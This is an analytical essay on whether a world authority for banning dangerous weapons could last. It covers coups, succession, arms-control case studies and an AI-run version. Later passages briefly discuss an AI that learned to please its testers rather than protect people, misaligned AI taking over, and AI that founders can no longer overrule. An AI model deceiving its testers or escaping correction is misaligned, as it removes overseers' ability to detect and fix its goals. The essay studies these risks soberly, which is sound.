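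Even the monarchies' rate is high for a security singleton. At 2 per cent per year, a regime has a 13 per cent chance of lasting a century and an average life of 50 years, about a sixth of the average that Ciliberti found for empires. At 13 per cent per year, its chance of lasting a century is about one in a million. The two kinds of study cover different periods, and many of the modern autocracies were new states in the middle of the Cold War. But one would expect this gap if states usually change hands several times before they collapse. A world authority might therefore face capture much more often than collapse, and its founders could easily plan for collapse instead.

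Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personal dictators went into exile, went to prison or died soon after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of the leaders of ruling parties. Leaders with more to fear have more reason to hold on to power, and Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want a personal dictator to leave may have to offer him a safe place to go. Nobody could offer that to the head of a world authority, since every possible refuge would be inside its territory. A constitution might instead guarantee the safety of former leaders, but this would work only if leaders trusted their successors to honour the guarantee.

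Recent events in Iran show how hard it can be to tell whether a regime has survived. Israeli and American airstrikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*). Mojtaba then disappeared from view. In August, *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) reported that former Iranian and Israeli intelligence officials thought the Revolutionary Guards, the force that protects the regime, might now dominate its main decisions. Those officials may be mistaken, and the Israelis among them are hardly neutral. If they are right, the Khamenei family still holds the title but the guards have taken control, much as the shoguns once did in Japan.

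### Choosing an heir

An autocrat takes a risk whether or not he names a successor. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) describes both risks. Without an heir, the ruler's supporters can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty after his death. They expect a struggle for power and prepare for it, and some may strike first. Kokkonen and Sundell call this the coordination problem. An agreed heir solves it but creates the crown-prince problem, because the heir gains from the ruler's death and can build a following while he waits.

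The economist Gordon Tullock thought that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, would reduce both uncertainty about the succession and the risk that the heir overthrows the ruler. Everyone knows who the heir is, and he is usually young enough to wait. Two other systems common in medieval Europe each dealt with only one of these problems. Elected kings had no crown prince to fear, but nobody knew who would come next. Where the throne passed to the king's brother, everyone knew the heir, but he was often too old to expect a long reign unless he removed the king.

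Kokkonen and Sundell tested Tullock's idea on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Substantially fewer lost their thrones to rebels or rivals under primogeniture than under other systems of succession. In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a later study of 27 monarchies, they also associate primogeniture with fewer civil wars at succession, longer reigns and longer-lived dynasties. Something similar seems to have been true in Rome. *Power laws in the Roman Empire*, which covers the western emperors up to AD 395, found that emperors who inherited the throne went significantly longer before a violent death.

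Europe was becoming safer for its rulers in any case. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, cited by Kokkonen and Sundell, found that about 1.1 monarchs were murdered for every hundred years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. Primogeniture spread over the same centuries, so it may get some credit for safety that other changes brought. However, Kokkonen and Sundell found a similar pattern among the few absolute monarchies that remain today, which Europe's growing safety can't explain.

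By 1801, every European monarchy had either adopted primogeniture or fallen to foreign enemies. Poland, for example, kept electing its kings until its neighbours divided it up. Rivals had eliminated the states with bad rules of succession, but a world authority would have no rivals to eliminate it. If its founders chose a bad rule, it might face recurring crises for centuries.

The alternatives to primogeniture provided an adult ready to lead an army against invaders, which a world authority would need less. But it could hardly leave control of dangerous weapons to whichever child was born first. Kokkonen and Sundell suggest a better model when they compare an autocracy to an arch, which falls if someone removes the keystone, and a democracy to a web of institutions that keep working when one of them changes its leader. A world authority built like a web could keep working after losing its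 leader. Its main danger would come from someone who made its institutions depend on them personally, as Svolik's established autocrats did with the parties and armies that had brought them to power.

### The guardianship dilemma

A force strong enough to protect a government is strong enough to overthrow it. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and they have traditionally concluded that a government facing a more powerful enemy runs a higher risk of a coup, because it needs a stronger army. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev argue that this overlooks a problem for the plotters, who would inherit the government's enemy and have to fight it with whatever forces the coup left them.

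A simplified model makes the two effects visible. It has three players: a ruler, a guard and an outside enemy of strength t. The ruler chooses the guard's strength m and its pay w, and the guard then decides whether to rebel. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. A loyal guard keeps its pay if it defeats the enemy, which has a probability of m/(m + t). A disloyal guard must first defeat the ruler's other supporters, who have strength g. The coup leaves it with only a fraction k of its strength, and with this it must defeat the enemy. If it wins both fights, it gains R, the value of ruling. The guard stays loyal if

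w/R ≥ [m/(m + g)] × [k(m + t)/(km + t)].

The first bracket is the chance that the coup succeeds, which rises with the strength of the guard. The second is the ratio of the rebels' chance against the enemy to a loyal guard's. It equals 1 if there is no enemy and falls towards k as the enemy becomes overwhelming. If the ruler's other supporters have a strength of 1 and the guard loses half its strength in a coup, the ruler must pay the guard the following shares of the value of ruling to keep it loyal.

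| Strength of the guard | No enemy | Enemy as strong as the guard | Enemy four times as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 28% |
| 4 | 80% | 53% | 44% |
| 19 | 95% | 63% | 53% |

A stronger guard costs more to keep loyal, as the traditional view predicts, but a guard of any given size costs less when the enemy is stronger. An ordinary ruler with no enemy can save money by keeping only a small guard, but a security singleton needs the guard in the bottom row because it has to police everyone on Earth. With no foreign enemy to discipline that guard, the singleton's rulers would have to give it 95 per cent of what it could gain by taking over, which would practically make it the owner of the authority.

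Hidden weapon-makers might deter coups as an enemy would, since anyone who seized the authority would have to take over the job of stopping them. But the deterrent would be weak. If the risk of catastrophe during a lapse is 20 per cent per century, as assumed earlier, a coup that suspended inspections for a month would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of allowing one. Plotters who hoped to rule the world might accept far worse odds. Inspectors who led a coup might not suspend inspections at all. The deterrent would be much stronger if weapons were so easy to make that a single week without inspections was likely to bring catastrophe, because even a successful coup could then kill the plotters.

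McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come mainly from uncertainty about the enemy. If the ruler and the army agree about how dangerous the enemy is, the ruler can usually adjust the army's pay and strength to keep it loyal. The risk of a coup arises when the army privately believes the danger is smaller than the ruler thinks, because it then has less reason to be loyal than he expects. In a security singleton, this difference in information could be permanent, because the inspectors would know far more than anyone else about how many people were trying to build forbidden weapons, and the government would rely mostly on them for that information.

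Pay raises a further difficulty, which the economists Timothy Besley and James Robinson examine in *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (2010). In their model, a government decides how large an army to have and how much to pay it, and the army decides whether to mount a coup. Good pay gives soldiers something to lose only if they believe it will continue. A government that can't credibly promise this may keep an army too small for the country's needs or accept the risk of a coup. A security singleton couldn't choose the small army without leaving places unpoliced. If its inspectors expected a budget cut after a long quiet period, they might also mount a coup before the cut came.

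Rulers have often split their forces so that each can watch the others. Suppose that, in the model, a guard of strength 4 is split into four forces of strength 1, and that the other three defend the ruler against any one that rebels. A coup by one force would have a 20 per cent chance of success, so if there were no enemy, each force would stay loyal for 20 per cent of the value of ruling. The ruler would have to give the four forces 80 per cent in total, the same as for the undivided guard. The advantage of the split is that ambitious commanders would have to find allies in secret, which would be hard under the authority's own surveillance. This advantage disappears if the forces outside the plot wait to see who wins.

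Guards can also bring down a government by refusing to act. Svolik recounts that the Romanian army stopped using force against protesters in December 1989, and within three days the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu could be arrested. He was then tried and shot. A tyrant who had captured a security singleton would face the same risk, which may be his subjects' best protection. Founders who replaced human guards with loyal machines would remove this protection along with the danger of a coup.

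### Rulers who do not age

If Caplan is right about succession, a ruler who never aged would be a great danger. Some rulers have tried to prolong their lives. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who drank supposed elixirs of immortality, some of which were probably poisonous, and Kim Il-Sung, the founder of North Korea, who funded longevity research and received transfusions of young people's blood.

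Longer lives might not keep dictators in power for much longer. *AGI and Lock-in* reports an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if ageing were eliminated, because most dictators lose power before old age can kill them. For example, a dictator with an 8 per cent chance per year of being overthrown and a 4 per cent chance of dying naturally rules for 8.3 years on average. Without natural death, he would rule for 12.5 years.

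But the average is a poor guide to the most secure rulers, who matter most here. If the chance of being overthrown is only 0.5 per cent per year, removing natural death extends the average rule from 22 years to 200. Hereditary monarchs may have been closer to this case than modern dictators are. *Survival and longevity of European rulers* examined 673 rulers who had lived to at least 40, and found that 582 died of natural causes, typically after about 27 years in power. Without natural deaths and with other risks unchanged, such a reign might have lasted very roughly 200 years. This is probably too high, because some who died naturally may have lost their thrones first. Even so, Sandberg's four years would tell us little about a world autocrat whom no ally could threaten.

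An authority could keep the same ruler and still change its purpose. Svolik cites historians who distinguish the Mao who listened to interests within the system before 1958 from the later Mao, who overrode them. A ruler who lived for a thousand years would have many more chances to change his mind, and fewer people able to stop him. Extending the lives of ordinary inspectors might be more useful, since some of them would remember why the founders created the authority.

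Life extension would also undermine hereditary succession, the solution that Europe's monarchies found. In Tullock's account, a young heir is patient because he expects to inherit the throne when his father dies. If the father never ages, the heir gains nothing by waiting, and neither do the ambitious officials below him.

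## Case studies of bodies set up to control dangerous technologies

A security singleton could avoid coups for centuries and still fail at the job its founders gave it. No organisation has held all of a singleton's powers, so the closest cases are partial ones: treaties and inspectorates for nuclear and biological weapons, gun control in an isolated Japan, and the American agencies that guard against hidden enemies and look after nuclear bombs.

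### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, the United States proposed a world authority that would have come close to a security singleton for nuclear weapons. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted the first version, the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, for the State Department. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not think inspections alone could stop governments from cheating. They wanted an international body to own the world's uranium mines and every atomic plant with military uses. It would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

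Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a tougher version on 14 June 1946. His speech, published by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that the authority own or manage all dangerous plants, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch thought the authority had to know more about bombs than anyone else to recognise when somebody was making one. This creates a guardianship dilemma, because its scientists would have been better able to build bombs than anyone they had to stop. The authority's monopoly on dangerous plants would have made inspection easier, since any such plant run by anyone else would have been an unmistakable sign of cheating.

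Baruch estimated that a country which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. This left little time for debate, so he insisted that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of violators in the UN Security Council. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, that each country punish its own violators, and that the veto remain. The commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

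The veto probably mattered little, though it received most of the attention at the time. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war without anyone's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe put more weight on the order of the plan's steps. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium resources first, while the United States kept its bombs and could still back out. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet secrets that Stalin considered vital. Stalin had already started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

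The plan failed openly within about six months. Because nobody ever tried it, it is good evidence that such an authority is hard to create, but very weak evidence about how long one would last. A technical error in the plan is more relevant to that question. Oppenheimer's group planned to supply countries with "denatured" nuclear fuel that supposedly could not be used in weapons, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that no such fuel is possible. An authority that followed this part of its founding plan would have distributed bomb material around the world. Baruch wanted the line between safe and dangerous activities to remain open to revision, which might have allowed the authority to correct the mistake in time.

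### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, is a much weaker body. It inspects nuclear plants but doesn't own them, and it cannot punish anyone. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the agency check their nuclear material. The five countries that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. Any country can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

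Iraq was a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) throughout the 1980s, when it ran a secret weapons programme. Much of the work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the research centre where inspectors were checking Iraq's declared material. The press had speculated about hidden work for years, but the IAEA had no hard information. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed, the Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. At first, Iraq still left the sites it had built for the weapons programme out of its declarations. Britain's Iraq Inquiry recounts that in July 1991, after two rounds of inspections, Iraq's foreign minister gave an account of what he still called a "peaceful nuclear programme".

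The inspectors did much better once they could go where they liked. When they left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, they had a coherent picture of the weapons programme and had dismantled it, according to an IAEA report that the Acronym Institute reproduces. But in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely because they believed that it still had forbidden weapons programmes. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. An inspectorate can therefore fail by missing a weapon or by failing to persuade powerful people that there isn't one. If a security singleton's inspectors failed in the second way, it might attack innocent people.

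The IAEA's members responded to the Iraqi programme by drawing up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The agency thinks Iraq could not have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha if inspectors had had these powers. But each country decides whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency began work in North Korea in 1992, and within a year their laboratory tests showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States, but expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal again in January 2003. The Security Council did not punish North Korea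 for leaving, and the country tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.

North Korea is the only country that has withdrawn from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty's members have accumulated roughly 9,000 years of membership between them, so the rate is one exit per 9,000 member-years. That is very low for any single member, but with about 190 members it produces an exit about every 50 years. A single exit was enough to create a new nuclear power, and with an "easy nukes" technology it could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

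Iran shows how badly inspection and enforcement can interfere with each other. Foreign intelligence services supplied much of what the world knows about its past weapons work. According to FDD (2019), a hawkish Washington think tank, Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse in January 2018 and took 55,000 pages of a secret nuclear archive. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports a complaint by four Western governments that the International Atomic Energy Agency has not been able to track Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at one undamaged power station.

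According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), the missing stockpile amounted to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors would normally verify such material every month. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that they had planned to visit on the day the bombing began. Iran's government says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening further attacks. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the known plants, but as a result inspectors no longer know where the uranium is. A singleton could avoid this trade-off only by occupying a suspect site before anyone moved the material.

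Iranian politicians have also discussed leaving the treaty, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) shows that they were still doing so in mid-November. One member of parliament said in September that senior officials had ruled out leaving, and that Iran should leave only if it had a nuclear weapon. On that reasoning, a country would stay under inspection until it had a weapon, when inspection could no longer stop it from getting one.

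### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block action.

The Soviet Union helped draft the treaty, and greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing it. In the early 1970s, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The weaponized smallpox and the 1979 anthrax leak described earlier both came from this programme. Soviet officials blamed the anthrax deaths on tainted meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of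 the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who defected, later said he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They had given up their programme in 1969, but he had no way to check. Without inspections, the ban neither exposed the cheats nor reassured people who might have hesitated to cheat if they had known the other side was complying.

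It isn't clear how much inspectors would have achieved. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and workers can clean it out before visitors arrive. When American and British experts toured several Biopreparat sites in 1991, what they saw made them very suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection scheme, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. Zaidi and Dafoe found the same conflict between openness and security in the 1946 negotiations over nuclear weapons. A singleton could overrule such objections, but its inspectors would still have to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

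### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a government that held back a weapon for centuries. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in huge numbers. After Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country, his government began licensing gunmaking in about 1607. From the 1630s, the shoguns also admitted almost no foreigners except a few closely supervised traders. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described this as an advanced country's choice to go back to the sword.

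Historians of Japan doubt much of this account. Regional lords kept arsenals throughout the period. The historian David Howell has described how common guns were in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. Demand for military guns would have fallen even without controls, because the civil wars had ended. The government restricted guns but never came close to eliminating them. The restrictions had a clearer effect on invention. Japanese soldiers still had matchlocks in the nineteenth century, long after European armies had replaced theirs.

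American warships arrived in 1853, almost 250 years after the controls began, and Japan's rulers could not keep them out. The shogunate and the regional lords rushed to buy modern weapons. In 1868, an alliance led by two of the lords' domains, Satsuma and Choshu, overthrew the shogunate.

The shoguns' control of guns is a somewhat encouraging case for a security singleton. With no foreign rival nearby, they slowed the weapon's development for about as long as an average empire lasts. But they could tolerate many violations, since a farmer with an illegal musket could not destroy a city. They also only had to control a skilled trade with a few main centres, a much easier task than keeping glass and batteries away from students. And their policy left them helpless against foreigners who had kept inventing. A global singleton would have no such outsiders at first, but it would face the same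 danger from a hidden laboratory or, eventually, a distant colony.

### A mandate that grew

Security agencies can also depart from their task. In 1975 and 1976, a US Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the country's intelligence agencies and found that they had repeatedly widened their domestic operations beyond the original purpose.

The FBI's COINTELPRO programme is the committee's best-known example. The bureau started it in 1956 to disrupt the American Communist Party, which had real links to a hostile foreign power. Over the next 15 years, the bureau extended it to other socialists, the Ku Klux Klan, black organisations and student protesters. Besides gathering information, agents broke up marriages, tried to get people fired, and in 1964 sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to make him kill himself. The former head of the FBI's domestic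 intelligence division testified that he had never heard anyone ask whether what they were doing was legal.

The FBI and the CIA kept investigating domestic groups even when they found nothing. The FBI watched the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, for some 25 years to see whether communists were influencing it. When the CIA told the White House that foreigners were not controlling the protests against the Vietnam War, the White House asked it to look harder. The law creating the CIA had denied it any role in internal security. Between 1960 and 1974, the FBI carried out more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but the government did not prosecute anyone for planning or advocating its overthrow.

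The officials of a security singleton would have the same reason to keep looking. A hidden weapon-maker leaves little evidence, so they could always take a fruitless search as a sign that the enemy was hiding well. They might also begin to watch critics of the inspections, on the theory that critics help weapon-makers, even unintentionally.

Outsiders exposed the abuses. In 1971, activists burgled a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent the files to newspapers, and in 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh revealed the CIA's domestic spying. Congress then set up permanent oversight committees and a special court to approve surveillance. These reforms did some good, but in 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting the telephone records of most Americans with that court's approval. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.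 The FBI never caught the 1971 burglars. A security singleton with cameras everywhere probably would have, and the public might then never have learned of the abuses.

### Six misplaced warheads

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded twelve cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber, unaware that six carried nuclear warheads. The bomber stood overnight without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, where it waited for several more hours. Nobody at Minot noticed that the warheads were missing, and about 36 hours passed before ground crew at Barksdale discovered them.

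Air Force rules required several crews to check the missiles, and one after another they failed to do so properly. The bomber's navigator looked only at the side that carried the harmless ones. The checks were not independent, because each crew assumed that the crew before it had done its job, and all of them worked in an organisation that had stopped treating these weapons as special. If four independent checks each missed one mistake in a hundred, together they would miss only one in a hundred million.

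A Pentagon task force led by Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, traced the error to a decline in attention to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. American bombers had come off nuclear alert in 1991. Ambitious officers made their careers elsewhere, especially once the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan began, and responsibility for the weapons passed to more junior people. A second review, led by the former defence secretary James Schlesinger, reached a similar conclusion in 2008. By then, the Pentagon had also discovered that it had sent Taiwan four fuses for nuclear missiles instead of helicopter batteries, a mistake that went unnoticed for about a year and a half.

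The defence secretary removed the Air Force's two top leaders, and the Air Force put its nuclear forces under a new command. Yet in 2014 it found that more than 90 missile officers at a base in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests or had known about it. Neglect of the country's most dangerous weapons had set in within 16 years of when the threat began to seem remote, and a security singleton might have to stay alert for a thousand times as long.

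### Why success removes the reason for the effort

Air Force personnel had less and less occasion to think about nuclear weapons, even though the Air Force had not decided that the weapons were harmless. A successful security singleton would create the same situation everywhere.

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that, without inspections, somebody would try to build a forbidden weapon about once a decade, and a 50% chance that nobody would ever try. If inspectors caught everyone but deterred nobody, there would be about ten arrests per century in the first case, so a century with none would be strong evidence that there was no danger. But if inspections deter every attempt, there will be no arrests in either case, so a quiet century should not change the odds. The better the authority deters people, the less evidence its citizens have that they need it. The authority could find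 out whether inspections are needed by suspending them for a while, but it exists to prevent such a lapse.

Small declines in care would greatly increase the risk. If there were still one attempt per decade and inspectors missed one in a thousand, a weapon would get through about once every 10,000 years. If boredom and budget cuts raised the miss rate to one in twenty, a weapon would get through about once every 200 years. To keep the risk to 0.007 per cent per century, which gives an even chance of going a million years without a failure, inspectors could miss only about one attempt in 140,000.

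Ordinary organisations become vigilant again after a scare. The IAEA gained new powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and the US Air Force reformed its handling of nuclear weapons after a crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles out of Minot Air Force Base in 2007. Neither failure led to a nuclear explosion, so both organisations had a chance to correct their mistakes. If a single missed weapon can devastate civilisation, a world authority may never get such a warning.

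### What these failures do and do not imply for a singleton

| Pattern | Main case | Time before it came to light | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Iraq's nuclear programme | About ten years | Defeat in war |
| Evasion | Soviet biological weapons | 14 years after the ban took effect | A defector |
| Exit | North Korea, 2003 | None | Its government announced it |
| Growing mandate | FBI, from 1956 | 15 years | Burglars, then the press and the Senate |
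| Fading vigilance | US nuclear bombers, 2007 | 36 hours for the flight, about 16 years for the decline | Ground crew, then official inquiries |

Evasion and exit succeeded largely because the controlling bodies were weak. The IAEA could not enter a building in Iraq without permission or keep North Korea in the treaty, while a singleton could do both. The failures of the FBI and the Air Force are more worrying, because both belonged to a powerful state and already had all the authority they needed over their own staff. Extra power would not have made the Air Force more careful, and it would have let the FBI do more harm. Safeguards such as expiry dates for special powers might help stop a mandate from growing, but they could also make it easier to let inspections lapse.

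A singleton would also lose several of the ways people discovered these failures. No foreign army could uncover its secrets, and a defector would have no other country to run to. The inspectors in North Korea and the ground crew at Barksdale show that an organisation can sometimes catch a problem by itself, but a singleton would have to rely almost entirely on its own checks.

These cases can't show how often control fails, because they are famous for having failed. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Bostrom counts only nine even now, and partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2023, inspectors confirmed that governments had destroyed all their declared stockpiles of chemical weapons. These are real achievements, but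 a failure rate that is tolerable with chemical weapons could be fatal with a black-ball technology.

There is also an error in the other direction, because any list of evasions omits those nobody has discovered. If Vladimir Pasechnik had not defected in 1989 and disclosed the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success in 1990.

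## The engineering case for an authority run by artificial intelligence

Many of the failures in the historical record began with the people who worked for an authority, who grew old, lost interest in the job, plotted against their rulers or found new enemies to investigate. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would allow an institution to do without such people, and that it could then pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which is a large part of a security singleton's purpose.

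Their argument requires machines about as capable as people, not superintelligent ones. They don't expect it to work as soon as AGI exists, because developers may need more time to give the machines stable goals. They also assume that most of the economic and military powers have already agreed to set up the institution, so they don't address the failure to agree that stopped the Baruch Plan. They claim that determined builders could make such an institution last, but say little about whether anyone will try.

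### Storing the purpose

A founding document records very little of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma that a new technology has created. An authority that relied on a written treaty would have the same problem as soon as somebody built a machine its drafters had never imagined.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing whole minds instead. If scientists learn to emulate human brains on computers, an authority could preserve its founders and consult them. If they don't, the founders could spend a long time explaining to an AI what their rules should mean in many kinds of unusual cases, and the authority could preserve that AI. The founders of a security singleton would have many cases to explain, such as when a vaccine plant becomes a weapons plant and which dangerous viruses a hospital may keep.

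A digital mind is a long string of numbers, and computers can preserve numbers exactly. Any storage device decays, but if the authority keeps several copies, it can compare them and restore any digit that has changed. More efficient error-correcting codes do the same with less storage. For a long enough message, they can make the chance of an error as small as desired while adding only a fixed proportion to its length.

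Computers also make mistakes while calculating, and one wrong step can spoil everything after it. In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a remedy in which several machines run each part of the calculation and pass on their most common answer. The number of machines has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as many machines as one of a million steps.

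### What extra copies can fix

Suppose each copy of the authority's founding mind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted each year, independently of the others, and the authority follows the majority. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two become corrupted, which has a probability of 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million. The last column of the table adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a fault that affects every copy at once.

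| Copies | Chance of a wrong majority | The same, with a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,010 in a million |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 10 in a million |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 10 in a million |

Without the shared fault, each extra pair of copies makes failure nearly 300 times rarer. If the authority repaired its seven copies every year, the chance of a wrong majority at least once in a million years would be about 1 in 29,000. This depends on the repairs. Without them, each copy would have an even chance of being corrupt after about 700 years, and there would be an even chance that most copies were corrupt.

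With the shared fault, the risk of failure never falls below 1 in 100,000 per year, however many copies the authority makes. That is only about 0.1 per cent per century, but it reduces the authority's chance of lasting a million years from almost certain to roughly 1 in 22,000.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when a single cause makes every copy of a system fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that a meteor hitting a computer would destroy every copy of the AI inside it. They would therefore spread the copies across the Earth, and eventually across space, and replace each one that is lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. But spreading out the copies does not correct a mistake they all share. If the founders' AI wrongly believed that a certain kind of virus could not spread between people, all seven copies would allow a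 laboratory to grow it, and error correction would preserve the false belief along with the rest of the AI.

A mistake of this kind may do no harm until the authority meets a situation that triggers it, so the risk depends on how often the authority faces new situations. Suppose each new situation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a shared mistake. If the authority faced one a day, its first failure would come after about 274 years on average, which is close to the average lifespan of Ciliberti's empires. If it faced one a century, it would have a 90 per cent chance of going a million years without a failure. Such an authority would have a reason to prevent change, because it would be much safer in a world that hardly changed.

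Founders could lower the floor by having separate teams build different minds. If each of three designs had its own 1 in 100,000 fault, and the faults were unrelated, a majority would fail only about 3 times in 10 billion. But the teams would probably share textbooks, data and assumptions, which could lead to shared faults. If only one fault in a hundred were common to all three designs, the floor would be 1 in 10 million, still a hundred times lower than with a single design. Variety helps because the other designs can outvote a flawed one. In the Forethought plan for a watchman in every star system, a flawed watchman might have no neighbours close enough to outvote it.

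### Replacing the guards

Human guards create the guardianship dilemma because they have ambitions of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would give every task that the institution needs for its survival to aligned AI. By "aligned" they mean that the AI is good at achieving the institution's goal and that any failures are accidental rather than attempts to defeat that goal. An aligned inspector might overlook a weapon but would never hide one. With such AI in every essential role, a coup by the guards would be impossible.

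The three authors offer several reasons to think that machines could be more reliable than officials. Nearly every official has other desires, such as status, sex or a long life, while designers might be able to build an AI that has only one goal. Testers could put the AI through many simulated crises before giving it any power. They might also be able to read its thoughts directly, which no government can do with its generals. The authors concede, however, that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people.

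Perhaps their best point is that an authority would need to solve only an easy version of the alignment problem. Human-level AI would be enough. It could be slow and expensive, because a dominant authority could ban any AI that might outcompete it. Its values would not have to match the founders' exactly. An AI that enforced a weapons ban could disagree with them about borderline cases, as long as it stopped every egregious use of the weapons and rarely interfered with ordinary life.

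Only an authority that is already dominant has the second of these advantages. Before then, its founders might be racing against less careful rivals. The founders could first set up a human-run authority and let it study AI for as long as necessary, but it would face the usual risks in the meantime. If the study took fifty years, an authority only as durable as Ciliberti's empires would have about a 15 per cent chance of collapsing before the AI was ready.

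Stopping every egregious use for a million years is also a demanding standard, and a loyal AI could still fall far short of it.

If the first alignment fails, the backups and supervisors would make matters worse. If the AI had learned to please its testers instead of protecting people, and nobody noticed, every backup would contain the wrong goal and the supervisors would correct any copy that began to depart from it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that misaligned AI would probably end up ruling the world if people kept building more capable systems without solving alignment. They suggest that an institution could start with moderate stability and add more over decades or centuries, as in MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity. That would give the founders time to find a mistake, but they could correct it only if they could still overrule the AI, and that power would also be useful to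 anyone planning a coup.

Emulated copies of the same person could fight one another, because people's goals are partly about themselves. Emulating the brains of trusted people might still seem safer than building new minds, since everyone would know roughly what they were getting. In his essay on path-dependence for Forethought, MacAskill imagines that Stalin uploads his mind and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks this regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. That seems doubtful, since each copy would want to be in charge and would know exactly how the others thought. A tyrant served by a new kind of mind that cared about the regime and not about itself would be more dangerous.

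### Keeping the machines from drifting

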